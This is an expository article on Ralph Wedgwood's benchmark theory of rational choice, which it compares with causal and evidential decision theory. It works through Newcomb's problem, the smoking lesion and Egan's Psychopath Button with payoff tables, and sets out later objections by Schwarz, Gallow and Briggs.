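# Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory and Newcomb's problem

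## Newcomb's problem and the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, 1969 to 2007

The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood proposed benchmark theory, an account of rational choice, in "Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem", published online in 2011 and in print in 2013. For each possible state of the world, the theory scores an option by how far the option's value lies above or below a reference value, the benchmark. It then weights each score by the probability of that state given that the agent takes the option.

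Ralph Wedgwood is a professor of philosophy at the University of Southern California (USC). He read classics and modern languages at Magdalen College, Oxford, then studied at King's College London and Cornell, where he finished his doctorate in 1994. According to his USC Dornsife page, he lectured for a year at Stirling, taught at MIT from 1995 to 2002 and at Oxford from 2002 to 2011, and joined USC in 2012, where he directed the School of Philosophy from 2022 to 2025. He works mainly on ethics and epistemology. Within ethics, most of his writing is on metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true) and the theory of rational choice, according to an author note at the bookseller Kraina Książek. His books include *The Nature of Normativity* (2007) and *The Value of Rationality* (2017).

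### Two ways of computing expected utility

*Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* contributes to a long argument between causal and evidential decision theory. Both theories rank options by expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent lists the relevant possibilities, multiplies the value of the option's outcome in each by a probability, and adds up the results. Wedgwood's draft leaves open whether "utility" means strength of preference or some more objective kind of goodness. The two theories disagree about which probabilities to use.

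A state of nature is a way the world might be that the agent is certain she cannot affect, such as the genes she was born with or the contents of a box that someone sealed yesterday. Write P(S) for the probability she gives to state S, P(S | A) for the probability of S given that she chooses option A, and u(A, S) for the value of A's outcome in S. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which most philosophers know from the work of Richard Jeffrey, scores an option as

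V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

and causal decision theory (CDT) scores it as

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

with both sums running over the states of nature. Under EDT each option gets its own set of probabilities. Under CDT every option gets the same set. Andy Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, gives a rough gloss: EDT favours the act you would be happiest to learn you had performed, and CDT the act most likely to bring about good results. If the choice is no evidence about the state, P(S | A) equals P(S) and the two formulas agree, which covers almost all ordinary decisions.

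CDT works only if the listed possibilities are states of nature. Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, shows why with a baseball bet. Harry is 90% sure that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox, and he must take one of two bets. The Yankees bet wins $1 or loses $2; the Red Sox bet wins $2 or loses $1. If Harry divides the possibilities by which team wins, the Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 and the Red Sox bet −$0.70. If he instead divides them into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet looks a dollar better in both cases, and using the same probabilities for both options would lead him to take it. The second division is bad because whether Harry wins depends partly on which bet he picks.

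### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratories in California, devised the problem that split causal and evidential decision theory. Robert Nozick, then a young philosopher at Princeton, heard of it from the scientist Martin David Kruskal at a party in 1963. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick as calling it "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick published the problem in 1969.

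A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including yours, has set out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. The being put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. You choose after the being has made its prediction and either put the money in the box or left it empty.

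| | $1,000,000 in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose you are practically certain that the prediction was right, and your utilities match the dollar amounts. The probability of the million is 1 given that you take one box and 0 given that you take both, so EDT assigns one-boxing a score of 1,000,000 and two-boxing a score of 1,000. EDT favors one-boxing even if the predictor is far from perfect. If the predictor's accuracy is r, one-boxing scores 1,000,000 × r and two-boxing scores 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − r), so one-boxing scores higher whenever r is greater than 0.5005.

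Causal decision theory uses the same probability p that the million is there for both choices. One-boxing then scores 1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing scores 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to 1,000,000 × p + 1,000. This is $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever p is.

That constant margin is the dominance argument in numerical form. One option strictly dominates another if it is better in every state, and weakly dominates it if it is never worse and sometimes better. Taking both boxes strictly dominates taking one. The argument is that since you cannot change what the opaque box contains, you should take the option that is better whatever it contains. Arntzenius illustrates this with a friend who shares your beliefs and values, learns something you do not know, and may tell you only what to do. Surely you should follow the friend's advice. A friend who had looked inside the opaque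 box would recommend taking both boxes whatever he saw, and you know that before he looks. An agent who follows EDT takes only the opaque box, and so rejects advice that she can foresee.

One-boxers reply with the question "Why ain'cha rich?" Predictably, people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. If money is the goal, they argue, it is odd to call the poorer group rational.

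Two-boxers reply that the rich were already rich before they chose. David Lewis's *Why Aincha Rich* (1981) says that the predictor has arranged for irrationality to be "richly pre-rewarded". Arntzenius adds a case in which the follower of EDT ends up poorer. Mary follows EDT and repeatedly faces Harry's two bets. Before each choice, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her bet. If she hears "win", the Red Sox bet promises $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears "lose", the Red Sox bet costs her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. So she always backs the Red Sox, and since the Yankees win nine games in ten, she loses 70 cents a game on average. An agent who follows CDT, and divides the possibilities by which team wins, ignores the announcements and makes an average of 70 cents a game. The case makes relative wealth a poor neutral test between the theories, though it does not prove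 that two-boxing is right. Lewis himself did not think that the point about pre-rewards should convert anyone. He concluded, with regret, that it was more two-boxer doctrine that one-boxers could consistently deny, rather than common ground.

Opinion has stayed divided. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly over what it is. Slate reported that readers who wrote to Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column favoured one box by five to two. Professional philosophers lean towards two boxes, which 39.0% chose in a 2020 survey, against 31.2% for one box, according to the *Newcomb's problem* page of Kris Yotam's wiki. The preference for two boxes is stronger among specialists. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a forum post on an earlier survey, reports that 19 of 31 decision theorists chose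 two boxes and 8 chose one.

### The smoking lesion

Some people distrust their judgment about a case as strange as Newcomb's problem, so critics of EDT often use medical examples, in which a common cause, rather than a predictor, links the act to the outcome. In Egan's version, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking does not cause cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than nonsmokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan prefers smoking to not smoking, whether or not she gets cancer.

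For illustration, suppose that cancer lowers Susan's utility by 100 and smoking raises it by 1. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and nobody else does. The probability that Susan has the lesion is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains.

- EDT scores smoking at 0.8 × (−99) + 0.2 × 1 = −79.
- EDT scores abstaining at 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20.
- CDT, with a single probability q for the lesion, scores smoking at 1 − 100q and abstaining at −100q.

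EDT favours abstaining by 59 and CDT favours smoking by 1. Egan thinks it is clear that Susan should smoke, since abstaining would deprive her of a pleasure without protecting her from anything. Lewis complained that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news", an objection that is more intuitive here than in Newcomb's problem.

Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. If the lesion works by giving people a craving, Susan can notice whether she has the craving before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, her choice may give her no further evidence about the lesion, in which case EDT also favours smoking by 1. The defence does not help if her choice is still evidence about the lesion after she has examined her desires.

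### The Psychopath Button

By the early 2000s many philosophers, including Egan, had accepted CDT for reasons like these. In a 2007 paper in the *Philosophical Review*, he argued that CDT has counterexamples too. In the best-known one, which David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to him, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Paul thinks the world would be much better without them. But he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

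Egan gave the case no payoffs. Wedgwood supplied some in the draft:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Leave the button alone | 0 | 0 |

Pressing does not make anyone a psychopath, so whether Paul is one counts as a state of nature. If his prior probability of being a psychopath is p, then under CDT pressing scores −90p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 100p, and not pressing scores 0. Pressing is therefore the better option whenever p is below 0.1. At p = 0.05, it scores +5. Yet if Paul does press, he should be almost certain that he has just killed himself. EDT accounts for this by using the probability that he is a psychopath given his choice. If that probability is 1 given that he presses and 0 given that he does not, pressing scores −90 and not pressing scores 0.

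Egan argues that CDT goes wrong because it makes the agent hold her prior opinions fixed even when the act under consideration would overturn them, so she can end up choosing the option that she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. He reports that "pretty much everyone" judges it irrational to press the button, though some people lack a clear intuition about a companion case, in which a would-be assassin may have a lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Arntzenius, however, says that he has no strong intuition about the button case either, and can imagine a causal theorist insisting that Paul should press.

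Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice must be ratifiable, meaning that no alternative has higher expected utility on the assumption that the agent has made that choice. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing meets this requirement. If the agent has chosen one box, taking both would have brought $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the agent has chosen both, taking only one would have brought nothing instead of $1,000.

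In the button case, neither of Paul's options is ratifiable. If we assume that he presses the button, then he is a psychopath, and pressing is worth −90 while not pressing is worth 0. If we assume that he doesn't press it, then he is not a psychopath, and pressing is worth +10 while not pressing is still worth 0. So if rational choices must be ratifiable, Paul has no rational choice. Wedgwood finds this hard to believe. He allows that some dilemmas may have no rational way out, and mentions Death in Damascus, in which a man tries to avoid Death by choosing between two cities although Death has already predicted where he will go. But the button case does not seem to him to be such a dilemma, and he thinks Paul should not press the button.

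### The causal theorists' answer

Defenders of CDT replied that Egan had applied their theory too early in Paul's deliberation. Paul starts out thinking he is probably not a psychopath, works out that pressing scores higher, and becomes inclined to press. That inclination is evidence that he is a psychopath, and he ought to take it into account before he acts.

Arntzenius turned this into a procedure, drawing on work by Brian Skyrms. When the agent finds that pressing scores higher, he raises his probability of pressing a little, raises his probability of being a psychopath to match, and calculates again. With Wedgwood's numbers the two probabilities are equal, because he treats pressing as conclusive evidence that he is a psychopath and refraining as conclusive evidence that he is not. At 0.05 pressing scores +5, so the probability of pressing goes up. At 0.2 it scores −10, so the probability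 comes down. It settles at 0.1, where both options score 0. Arntzenius holds that a rational agent ends his deliberation in this balanced state and that decision theory assesses the state, not the act that follows, a view he calls "odd, to say the least".

James Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, reached a similar conclusion from a simpler principle, that an agent should act on her expected utilities only once her beliefs include all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause. Joyce compares Egan's agent to a blackjack player who works out the odds and asks for another card without first looking at the one lying face down in front of her. She should have looked, even if her arithmetic is right. Joyce adds the condition that the agent's discovery of her own preference must bear on the state in question. Where it does not, he says, CDT recommends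 the risky act at once, and is right to.

This is a good reply to the charge that CDT tells Paul to press straight away, but a weaker defence of what most people believe about the case. At the balance point the two options are tied, and Joyce holds that the agent may rationally take either, even one she knows she will regret. Wolfgang Schwarz likewise says that CDT should leave the agent undecided, and unsure whether she is a psychopath. Egan and Wedgwood think that not pressing is the only rational choice, but none of these versions of CDT implies that pressing is irrational.

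The common judgment may also not deserve so much deference. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem does not already refute CDT, Egan's cases do not either. This argument has some force, because in both the act is only evidence of a state that it cannot affect. Anyone who wants to two-box but not press the button needs to explain why the evidence should matter in the second case and not in the first.

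The relevant difference may lie in the payoffs. Two-boxing and smoking are better than their alternatives in every state, whereas pressing the button is better in one state and much worse in the other.

| | EDT | CDT on prior probabilities | The verdict Wedgwood wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Smoking lesion | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Psychopath Button | Leave it | Press, if p is below 0.1 | Leave it |

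Neither theory matches the whole last column. Egan thought that his cases refuted CDT and that the older ones refuted EDT, but he wrote, "I wish that I had another theory to offer in its place." Wedgwood tried to supply one that stayed as close to CDT as possible.

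## The theory Wedgwood proposed and its verdicts when there are two options

Wedgwood's benchmark theory (BT) takes one feature from each of the older theories. It judges each option by the probabilities that hold if the agent chooses it, as EDT does, and it ignores how good or bad a state of nature is in itself, as CDT does. The draft argues for the two features separately.

### Why each option needs its own probabilities

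The first argument starts from belief. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" can be true of someone, and that person's evidence can even make it nearly certain. But nobody can believe it and be right, because anyone who believes the whole sentence believes that it is raining, which makes the second half false. Wedgwood, who credits the example to Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi, thinks it irrational to believe the sentence "even for a split second", however strong the evidence.

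He explains this by saying that the goal of theoretical reasoning is to believe truths. A belief achieves that goal only if its content is true when one believes it, so the probability that should guide a belief is the probability of the proposition on the assumption that one believes it. For the rain sentence, that probability is close to zero.

Wedgwood carries the point over to choice. Some acts might have a wonderful outcome if you did them by accident but not if you did them because you had chosen to, and such acts are no use to someone who is choosing. What matters is how things will go if you choose the option, so the probabilities for judging option A should assume that you choose A. (He sets aside weakness of will and trembling hands by considering only options that the agent is practically certain to carry out once she has chosen them.)

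A causal decision theorist can accept the rain example and resist the conclusion, because believing the rain sentence makes it false, whereas pressing Egan's button does not make Paul a psychopath. The rain belief also fails a rule that evaluates a belief by whether it would be true if one held it, and the corresponding rule for choice is close to CDT. Wedgwood rejects this rule in a note because David Lewis showed that the probabilities of such conditionals need not behave as probabilities should. That technical difficulty does not remove the difference between causing a state and merely indicating it. Wedgwood calls his conclusion only "prima facie plausible". Much of the case for it rests on the button example, where what seems to matter is how much more likely Paul is to be a psychopath if he presses than if he does not.

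The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives a more direct argument in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020). CDT may recommend an option to an agent and then, once she has decided on it, treat her decision as new evidence and recommend the opposite. But she could have foreseen that evidence. Gallow holds that if you know what you would learn by deciding on an act, you can take it into account before you decide.

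### What Gandalf told Frodo

The second argument gave the paper its title. In Tolkien's *The Fellowship of the Ring*, Frodo wishes that the dark lord Sauron had not returned in his time. The wizard Gandalf answers that everyone who lives to see such times wishes the same, but that all they have to decide is "what to do with the time that is given us". Wedgwood takes the "time" to be the actual state of nature. Nobody can choose a nicer state, however natural it is to wish for one, so how nice the state is has no bearing on what to do in it.

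If the agent knows which state she is in, the right choice is whichever option is best in that state, so she needs only to compare her options there. If she does not know, she has to weigh the states against each other, because option A may be better than option B in one state and worse in another. Wedgwood suggests that she should weigh only how much better A is than B in the first state against how much worse it is in the second, and never compare the value of A in one state with the value of B in another.

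According to Wedgwood, one-boxers in Newcomb's problem compare the $1,000,000 that taking one box brings in one state with the $1,000 that taking both brings in the other. If they compared the two options within each state, they would find that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either state.

CDT already follows Gandalf's advice. It uses the same state probabilities for both options, so its margin between them is Σ P(S) × [u(A, S) − u(B, S)], which depends on the utilities only through differences within states. Suppose we subtract $1,000,000 from both outcomes in the state where the opaque box is full. Both states then pay nothing for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. CDT still favours two-boxing by $1,000. If the predictor is practically certain to be right, EDT switches from favouring one-boxing by $999,000 to favouring two-boxing by $1,000, even though we changed only how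 pleasant one state is.

Wedgwood compares this feature of CDT with utilitarianism. In the comparison, each state is a group of people, and its probability is the group's share of the population. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a utilitarian choosing between two policies for a fixed population needs to know only how much each person would gain or lose, not who is well off. EDT is more like utilitarianism when the policies also affect the size of the population.

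The argument is unlikely to move a committed one-boxer, who can agree that the state is beyond her control and still think that she should choose the option that goes with the better state. Wedgwood also suggests rather than proves the step from certainty to uncertainty, introducing it with a "perhaps". The argument is better read as an explanation of where the one-boxer's reasoning goes wrong, for people who already find two-boxing rational.

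### The formula, and the three standard cases

If every option has the same probabilities, as in CDT, the general niceness of each state cancels out when the agent compares the options. Once each option has its own probabilities, it no longer cancels, and the result is EDT. Wedgwood's solution is to subtract it first. He counts only an option's comparative value, which is its value in a state minus the benchmark b(S) for that state. The score of option A is

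C(A) = Σ P(S | A) × [u(A, S) − b(S)]

and a rational choice is one with the highest score. With two options, A and B, Wedgwood puts the benchmark at the midpoint, which he regards as the neutral setting:

b(S) = [u(A, S) + u(B, S)] / 2

Comparative value is then half the difference in value between the two options. Wedgwood notes that this is in effect the measure the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in their 1982 theory of regret and rejoicing.

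In Newcomb's problem the benchmark is $1,000,500 if the opaque box is full and $500 if it is empty. The comparative values are:

| | $1,000,000 in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | −500 | −500 |
| Take both boxes | +500 | +500 |

Two-boxing scores +500 and one-boxing scores −500 whatever the predictor predicted, so the predictor's accuracy makes no difference. The *Decision Theory FAQ*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone who thinks one-boxing is rational will consider this a mistake.

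The smoking lesion case works the same way. As before, cancer has a utility of −100 for Susan and smoking has a utility of 1. If she has the lesion, smoking is worth −99 and abstaining −100, so the benchmark is −99.5. If she does not, the values are 1 and 0, and the benchmark is 0.5. Smoking is 0.5 above the benchmark in both states and abstaining is 0.5 below it. Smoking therefore scores +0.5 and abstaining −0.5, and the disutility of cancer, which outweighed everything else under EDT, does not affect either score.

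Wedgwood's draft has no medical cases, but other writers have applied the theory to them. The *Decision Theory FAQ* uses a variant in which a gene causes both gum-chewing and throat abscesses, while chewing gum helps against abscesses, and finds that BT favours chewing. R. A. Briggs, in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), likewise writes that in medical cases CDT and BT seem right and EDT seems wrong.

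In the Psychopath Button case the rows are no longer constant:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −45 | +5 |
| Leave the button alone | +45 | −5 |

If Paul presses, he is a psychopath, so pressing scores −45. If he leaves the button alone, he is not one, so leaving it scores −5. (In his own tables for this step, Wedgwood uses a loss of 100 instead of 90, which changes −45 to −50.) Both scores are negative because neither option is ratifiable, but BT does not require ratifiability. Under BT, Paul should leave the button alone because that is the smaller mistake.

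BT therefore gives the verdict Wedgwood wanted in all three cases.

### What the rule amounts to

A little algebra shows why. Let d(S) be the difference u(A, S) − u(B, S). With a midpoint benchmark, A's comparative value in each state is ½d(S) and B's is −½d(S). The scores are

C(A) = Σ P(S | A) × ½d(S)

C(B) = −Σ P(S | B) × ½d(S)

and subtracting the second from the first gives

C(A) − C(B) = Σ ½[P(S | A) + P(S | B)] × d(S)

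A beats B exactly when the differences in value, each weighted by the average of the two conditional probabilities, add up to more than zero.

That average, ½P(S | A) + ½P(S | B), is the unconditional probability of S for an agent who thinks she is equally likely to choose A or B. The right-hand side is therefore the margin that CDT would give her. So when there are two options, BT is equivalent to CDT for an agent who gives each option a credence of one half. In the button case, such an agent gives a 50% probability to being a psychopath. CDT then scores pressing at 10 − 100 × 0.5 = −40 and not pressing at 0. The gap is 40, the same as between BT's scores of −45 and −5.

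If A strictly dominates B, every d(S) is positive. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the sum is positive and the theory favors A whatever the probabilities are. If A only weakly dominates B, the theory still favors A, provided that a state in which A is better has positive probability given at least one of the two choices. If the states are independent of the choice, P(S | A) and P(S | B) both equal P(S), so the formula becomes the ordinary CDT margin.

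The formula also meets Ahmed's challenge to give a reason for treating the button case differently from Newcomb's problem. The evidence a choice provides affects only the weights, which decide the button case but cannot overturn dominance.

BT still differs from ordinary CDT, which uses the agent's actual credence about her own choice. In one of Gallow's cases, a version of Death in Damascus, Death is in Damascus with probability 0.9 if you go there, and in Aleppo with probability 0.6 if you go there. Living is worth 10 and dying 0. Under CDT, Aleppo is better if your credence that you will go there is below 0.8, and Damascus is better if it is above, so once you are confident enough that you will go to one city, CDT recommends the other. BT scores Aleppo at −1 and Damascus at −4, so it recommends Aleppo. Wedgwood had allowed that Death in Damascus might have no rational option, but with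 these numbers his theory gives one. If Death were equally good at predicting both choices, the two cities would tie under BT.

Gallow's other case replaces Death with a fairy godmother who leaves cake in the predicted city, with the same probabilities. CDT favours Aleppo if you are initially more than 80% confident of going there, and Damascus otherwise. BT scores Damascus at +4 and Aleppo at +1, whatever your initial confidence.

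Gallow reached the same two-option rule by a different argument. Gallow agrees with EDT that an agent should attend to the news her choice brings, but thinks she should ignore news about what the world has provided for her. On this account, she should prefer the act that brings the best news about how much it improves on the alternative, which Gallow calls "improvement news". David Barnett defends the same rule for two options in a manuscript, and shows that it is equivalent to Wedgwood's when the benchmark is an average.

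BT treats every agent as if she were undecided, with credence one half in each option, which may look arbitrary. Gallow regards it as a virtue that the advice does not depend on what the agent expects to choose, and the idea has some support among causal theorists. Joyce, whom Gallow quotes, holds that a deliberating agent may set her probabilities for her own acts "at will". But being free to adopt any credence does not give her a reason to adopt one half. In BT that number comes from scoring each option on the assumption that it is chosen and then comparing the scores directly.

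### Left and Right

Wedgwood's draft includes a case where BT disagrees with EDT even though neither option dominates. A reliable predictor, Alice, has put money in two boxes, and you must take exactly one box.

| | Alice predicted Left | Alice predicted Right |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $100 | $1,000 |
| Take Right | $120 | $500 |

If you are certain that Alice predicted correctly, EDT recommends Right, because Right pays $500 and Left pays $100. BT recommends Left, because Left falls $10 short of its benchmark of $110, while Right falls $250 short of its benchmark of $750. CDT recommends Left unless you are more than about 96% sure that Alice predicted Left, in which case it recommends Right.

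Wedgwood finds BT's verdict acceptable. A person who takes Right can be sure of having passed up an extra $500, while a person who takes Left has passed up only $20. He thinks taking Right is another way of giving oneself good news about a state one cannot affect. But he reports that many philosophers he asked disagreed.

Their disagreement is understandable, because people who take Left leave with $100 and people who take Right leave with $500. The question "Why ain'cha rich?" therefore arises again, and this time the two-boxer's best reply is unavailable. That reply relies on your being able to foresee what Arntzenius's well-informed friend would advise, as you can in Newcomb's problem. You can't foresee it here, because the friend would say "Right" if Alice had predicted Left and "Left" if she had predicted Right. The case for Left rests entirely on the claim that only differences within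 states matter, and someone who two-boxes because of dominance can reject that claim.

### Raising the prize

Changing just one value in the button case causes more trouble. In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* (2013), Schwarz raises the value of pressing for a non-psychopath from 10 to 100.

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +100 |
| Leave the button alone | 0 | 0 |

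Pressing still scores −45. Not pressing now scores −50, because if Paul doesn't press, he is not a psychopath and has missed a prize of 100. So according to BT, Paul should press, although doing so would still almost surely kill him. Schwarz does not share the intuition that pressing is clearly wrong in the original case. To the extent that he can feel it, it comes from the thought that pressing is virtually guaranteed to kill Paul, which doesn't depend on the size of a prize Paul would almost certainly not receive.

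Each choice is conclusive evidence for a different state, so the derived formula gives each state an average weight of one half. The margin for pressing is ½ × (−90) + ½ × 100 = +5. Because the weights are equal, BT adds up the gains and losses, and it recommends pressing whenever the prize is worth more than 90.

With a prize of exactly 100, a small change in the probabilities can reverse BT's recommendation to press. If Paul's chance of being a psychopath, given that he left the button alone, were more than about 5%, the average weight on that state would be high enough for BT to tell him not to press. This does little to defend BT, since a larger prize would bring the problem back. With a prize of 1,000, BT would recommend pressing even if that chance were 80%.

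A defender could give a better answer in Gallow's terms, though it is not Wedgwood's own. If Paul presses, he learns that he would have been better off by 90 had he refrained, and if he refrains, he learns that he would have been better off by 100 had he pressed. Someone who objects that pressing will almost surely kill him is considering only the first of these losses. If he refrains, he will almost surely miss a gain that, by stipulation, matters more to him than the loss from pressing. If that sounds absurd, it may be because people find it hard to take the stipulated 100 seriously when the story is about killing psychopaths.

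The answer is consistent, but it removes some of the support that the original case gave the theory. In the draft, Wedgwood says that Paul should not press because, in pressing, he should be certain that he is a psychopath and is killing himself. That reason does not depend on the prize, so it applies equally when the prize is 100. BT instead condemns pressing in the original case because dying is a much bigger loss than missing a prize of 10. Egan's case cannot show which reason lies behind the common judgment, because both count against pressing when the prize is 10. In Schwarz's case only the first does, so anyone who still thinks that Paul should not press has been relying on a reason that BT does not recognise.

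## Choices with three or more options, and the objections made since 2010

When there are more than two options, Wedgwood's draft has an obvious candidate for a state's benchmark, the average value of all the options, but he rejects it because it includes options you would never think of taking. At any moment you could give all your money to the politician you most despise, or commit a crime in a way that guarantees your arrest, and each such option lowers the average.

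### One dreadful option is enough

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem you also have k dreadful options, each worth −D whatever the opaque box contains. The benchmark is then (2,001,000 − kD)/(k + 2) if the box is full and (1,000 − kD)/(k + 2) if it is empty. If the predictor is practically certain to be right, one-boxing scores 1,000,000 minus the first benchmark and two-boxing scores 1,000 minus the second. One-boxing therefore leads by

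999,000 − 2,000,000/(k + 2)

The payoff of the dreadful options, D, cancels out, so its size makes no difference. With no dreadful options, one-boxing's lead over two-boxing is −1,000, so two-boxing wins. With one, the lead is about +332,333, so one-boxing wins. As the number of dreadful options, k, grows, the lead approaches 999,000, which is the margin EDT gives.

This happens because an option that is equally bad in every state pulls all the benchmarks towards the same number. Once they are nearly equal, subtracting them hardly affects the ranking, so BT effectively becomes EDT.

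Wedgwood's own illustration uses the Left and Right case, and he stipulates the scores to avoid a "long and tedious" calculation. With k dreadful options, the same algebra gives Right a lead of 400 − 1,280/(k + 2), so two are enough to change the recommendation from Left to Right.

### Wedgwood's repairs

If the benchmark were the best value in each state, dreadful options would have no influence, and BT would tell the agent to minimise expected regret. Wedgwood objects that this ignores how far an option beats its rivals. Suppose choosing A indicates a state in which A is better than B by 1, and choosing B indicates a state in which B is better than A by 100. Both options score 0, though there seems to be an obvious reason to prefer B.

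Using the worst value as the benchmark instead, which Wedgwood calls maximising expected relief, has the opposite fault. In the Psychopath Button case, each choice indicates the state in which it is the worse option. Both choices therefore score 0, and the theory treats a loss of 90 the same as a loss of 10.

Wedgwood therefore keeps the average but restricts which options count toward it. In his first repair, the agent ignores any option that she is virtually certain she will never choose, and any option that another option at least weakly dominates. The benchmark is the average of the rest.

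His second repair starts with the same exclusions but allows many benchmarks, one for each subset of the remaining options. The agent discards any option that fails to come top on every one of these benchmarks. She repeats this until she can discard no more, and any options that remain are rational.

Taken literally, the second repair no longer gives the verdict that prompted the theory, because a subset can contain just one option. If the benchmark is the value of pressing the button, pressing scores 0 and not pressing scores −10. If the benchmark is the value of not pressing, pressing scores −90 and not pressing scores 0. Each option scores highest under one benchmark, so both count as rational. Requiring each subset to contain at least two options would fix this. Wedgwood offers both repairs only to make it plausible that the problem has a solution.

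### Trouble with the exclusions

Wedgwood denies that excluding dominated options is ad hoc. He argues that a dominated option loses every pairwise comparison with the option that dominates it, wherever the benchmark lies and whatever the probabilities, as long as none of them is zero.

Schwarz replies that if choosing a dominated option is always wrong, a decision theory should show this rather than assume it. EDT's defenders deliberately choose a dominated option in Newcomb's problem. Abelard Podgorski adds in *Tournament Decision Theory* that EDT would also recommend two-boxing if it first eliminated dominated options. This objection is serious because two-boxing was supposed to be an advantage of BT over EDT.

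The other exclusion helps even less, because we can stipulate that the agent is not certain she will avoid a bad option. Schwarz points out that if we instead assume she is certain she will avoid every irrational option, the rest of decision theory is redundant.

Schwarz also shows what BT does without the exclusions. You can press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that your duplicate in another room will do the same as you. Your payoffs are:

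| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Press green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Press neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The three benchmarks are 40, 30 and 100. Since your twin will almost certainly match you, red scores 5 − 40 = −35, green scores 0 − 30 = −30 and neither scores 60 − 100 = −40. BT therefore recommends green, even though green pays less than $60 whatever your twin does and choosing neither guarantees $60.

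The exclusion rule removes green, but BT's new recommendation is hardly better. With only red and neither left, the relevant benchmarks are 32.5 and 130, so red scores −27.5 and neither scores −70. BT therefore recommends red, even though you should expect to get $5 if you choose it. This is the raised-prize problem again, because BT treats missing a possible $200 as worse than losing most of the sure $60 you would get by choosing neither.

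In another of Schwarz's cases, no option dominates any other:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Press green | $5 | $5 | −$40 |
| Press neither | $0 | $10 | $0 |

The benchmarks are 5, 5 and −10, and the scores are +5 for red, 0 for green and +10 for neither. You should expect $10 from red and nothing from pressing neither, and red is the only ratifiable option, yet BT recommends pressing neither. This is because the −$40 lowers the benchmark in the third column to −10, so a payoff of nothing there scores +10.

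Wedgwood's second repair does better here, provided that each subset has at least two members and the agent uses the same subset in every state. Green never ranks first, so it is eliminated, and red then beats "neither". But Schwarz gives a companion case in which green pays $0, $10 and −$40 and "neither" pays $5, $5 and $0. The same procedure then eliminates red first and selects "neither", again with an expected payoff of $0.

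A bad option can also escape the exclusion rule if it is the best option in some state, however improbable. Schwarz adds an option X to the button case, worth −210 if Paul is a psychopath and −10 if he is not. The benchmarks become −100 and 0, so pressing scores +10 and leaving the button alone scores 0. Leaving the button alone dominates X, so Wedgwood may exclude X. But if X is the best option in some further state with a negligible probability, then, as Briggs pointed out, nothing dominates it, and it still seems that adding X should not affect whether Paul presses the button.

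The extra option does not have to be bad, either. Gallow argues that adding a clone, an option identical to an existing one in every respect the agent cares about, should never affect her other preferences. With ten identical buttons instead of one, Paul's benchmark is −81.8 if he is a psychopath and 9.1 if he is not. Pressing any button then scores −8.2 and pressing none scores −9.1, so under BT he should press one. No option dominates another here, and Paul need not be certain that he will leave the buttons alone. A defender could treat identical options as one, but would then have to say how similar options must be to count as one.

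### Options as voters

In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, Briggs argues that no decision theory can do everything we want. Briggs treats the agent's possible future selves as voters and her options as candidates. Each option has one corresponding voter, the self who has chosen it, and she rates every option given that she has made that choice. A decision theory is then a rule for combining the ratings.

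Podgorski restates the two conditions that Briggs showed to be incompatible:

- If no voter rates B above A, and at least one rates A above B, then A ranks above B.
- How A ranks against B depends only on the ratings given by the A voter and the B voter.

No rule can satisfy both conditions, as a small example shows. There are three boxes, A, B and C. A perfect predictor leaves B empty and puts a dollar in A only if it predicts that you will take C. Only the C voter rates A and B differently, and she prefers A, so by the first condition A ranks above B. Now suppose that the predictor puts the dollar in B instead and leaves A empty. By the first condition, B now ranks above A. But the A voter and the B voter rate everything as before, so by the second condition the ranking of A and B cannot have changed.

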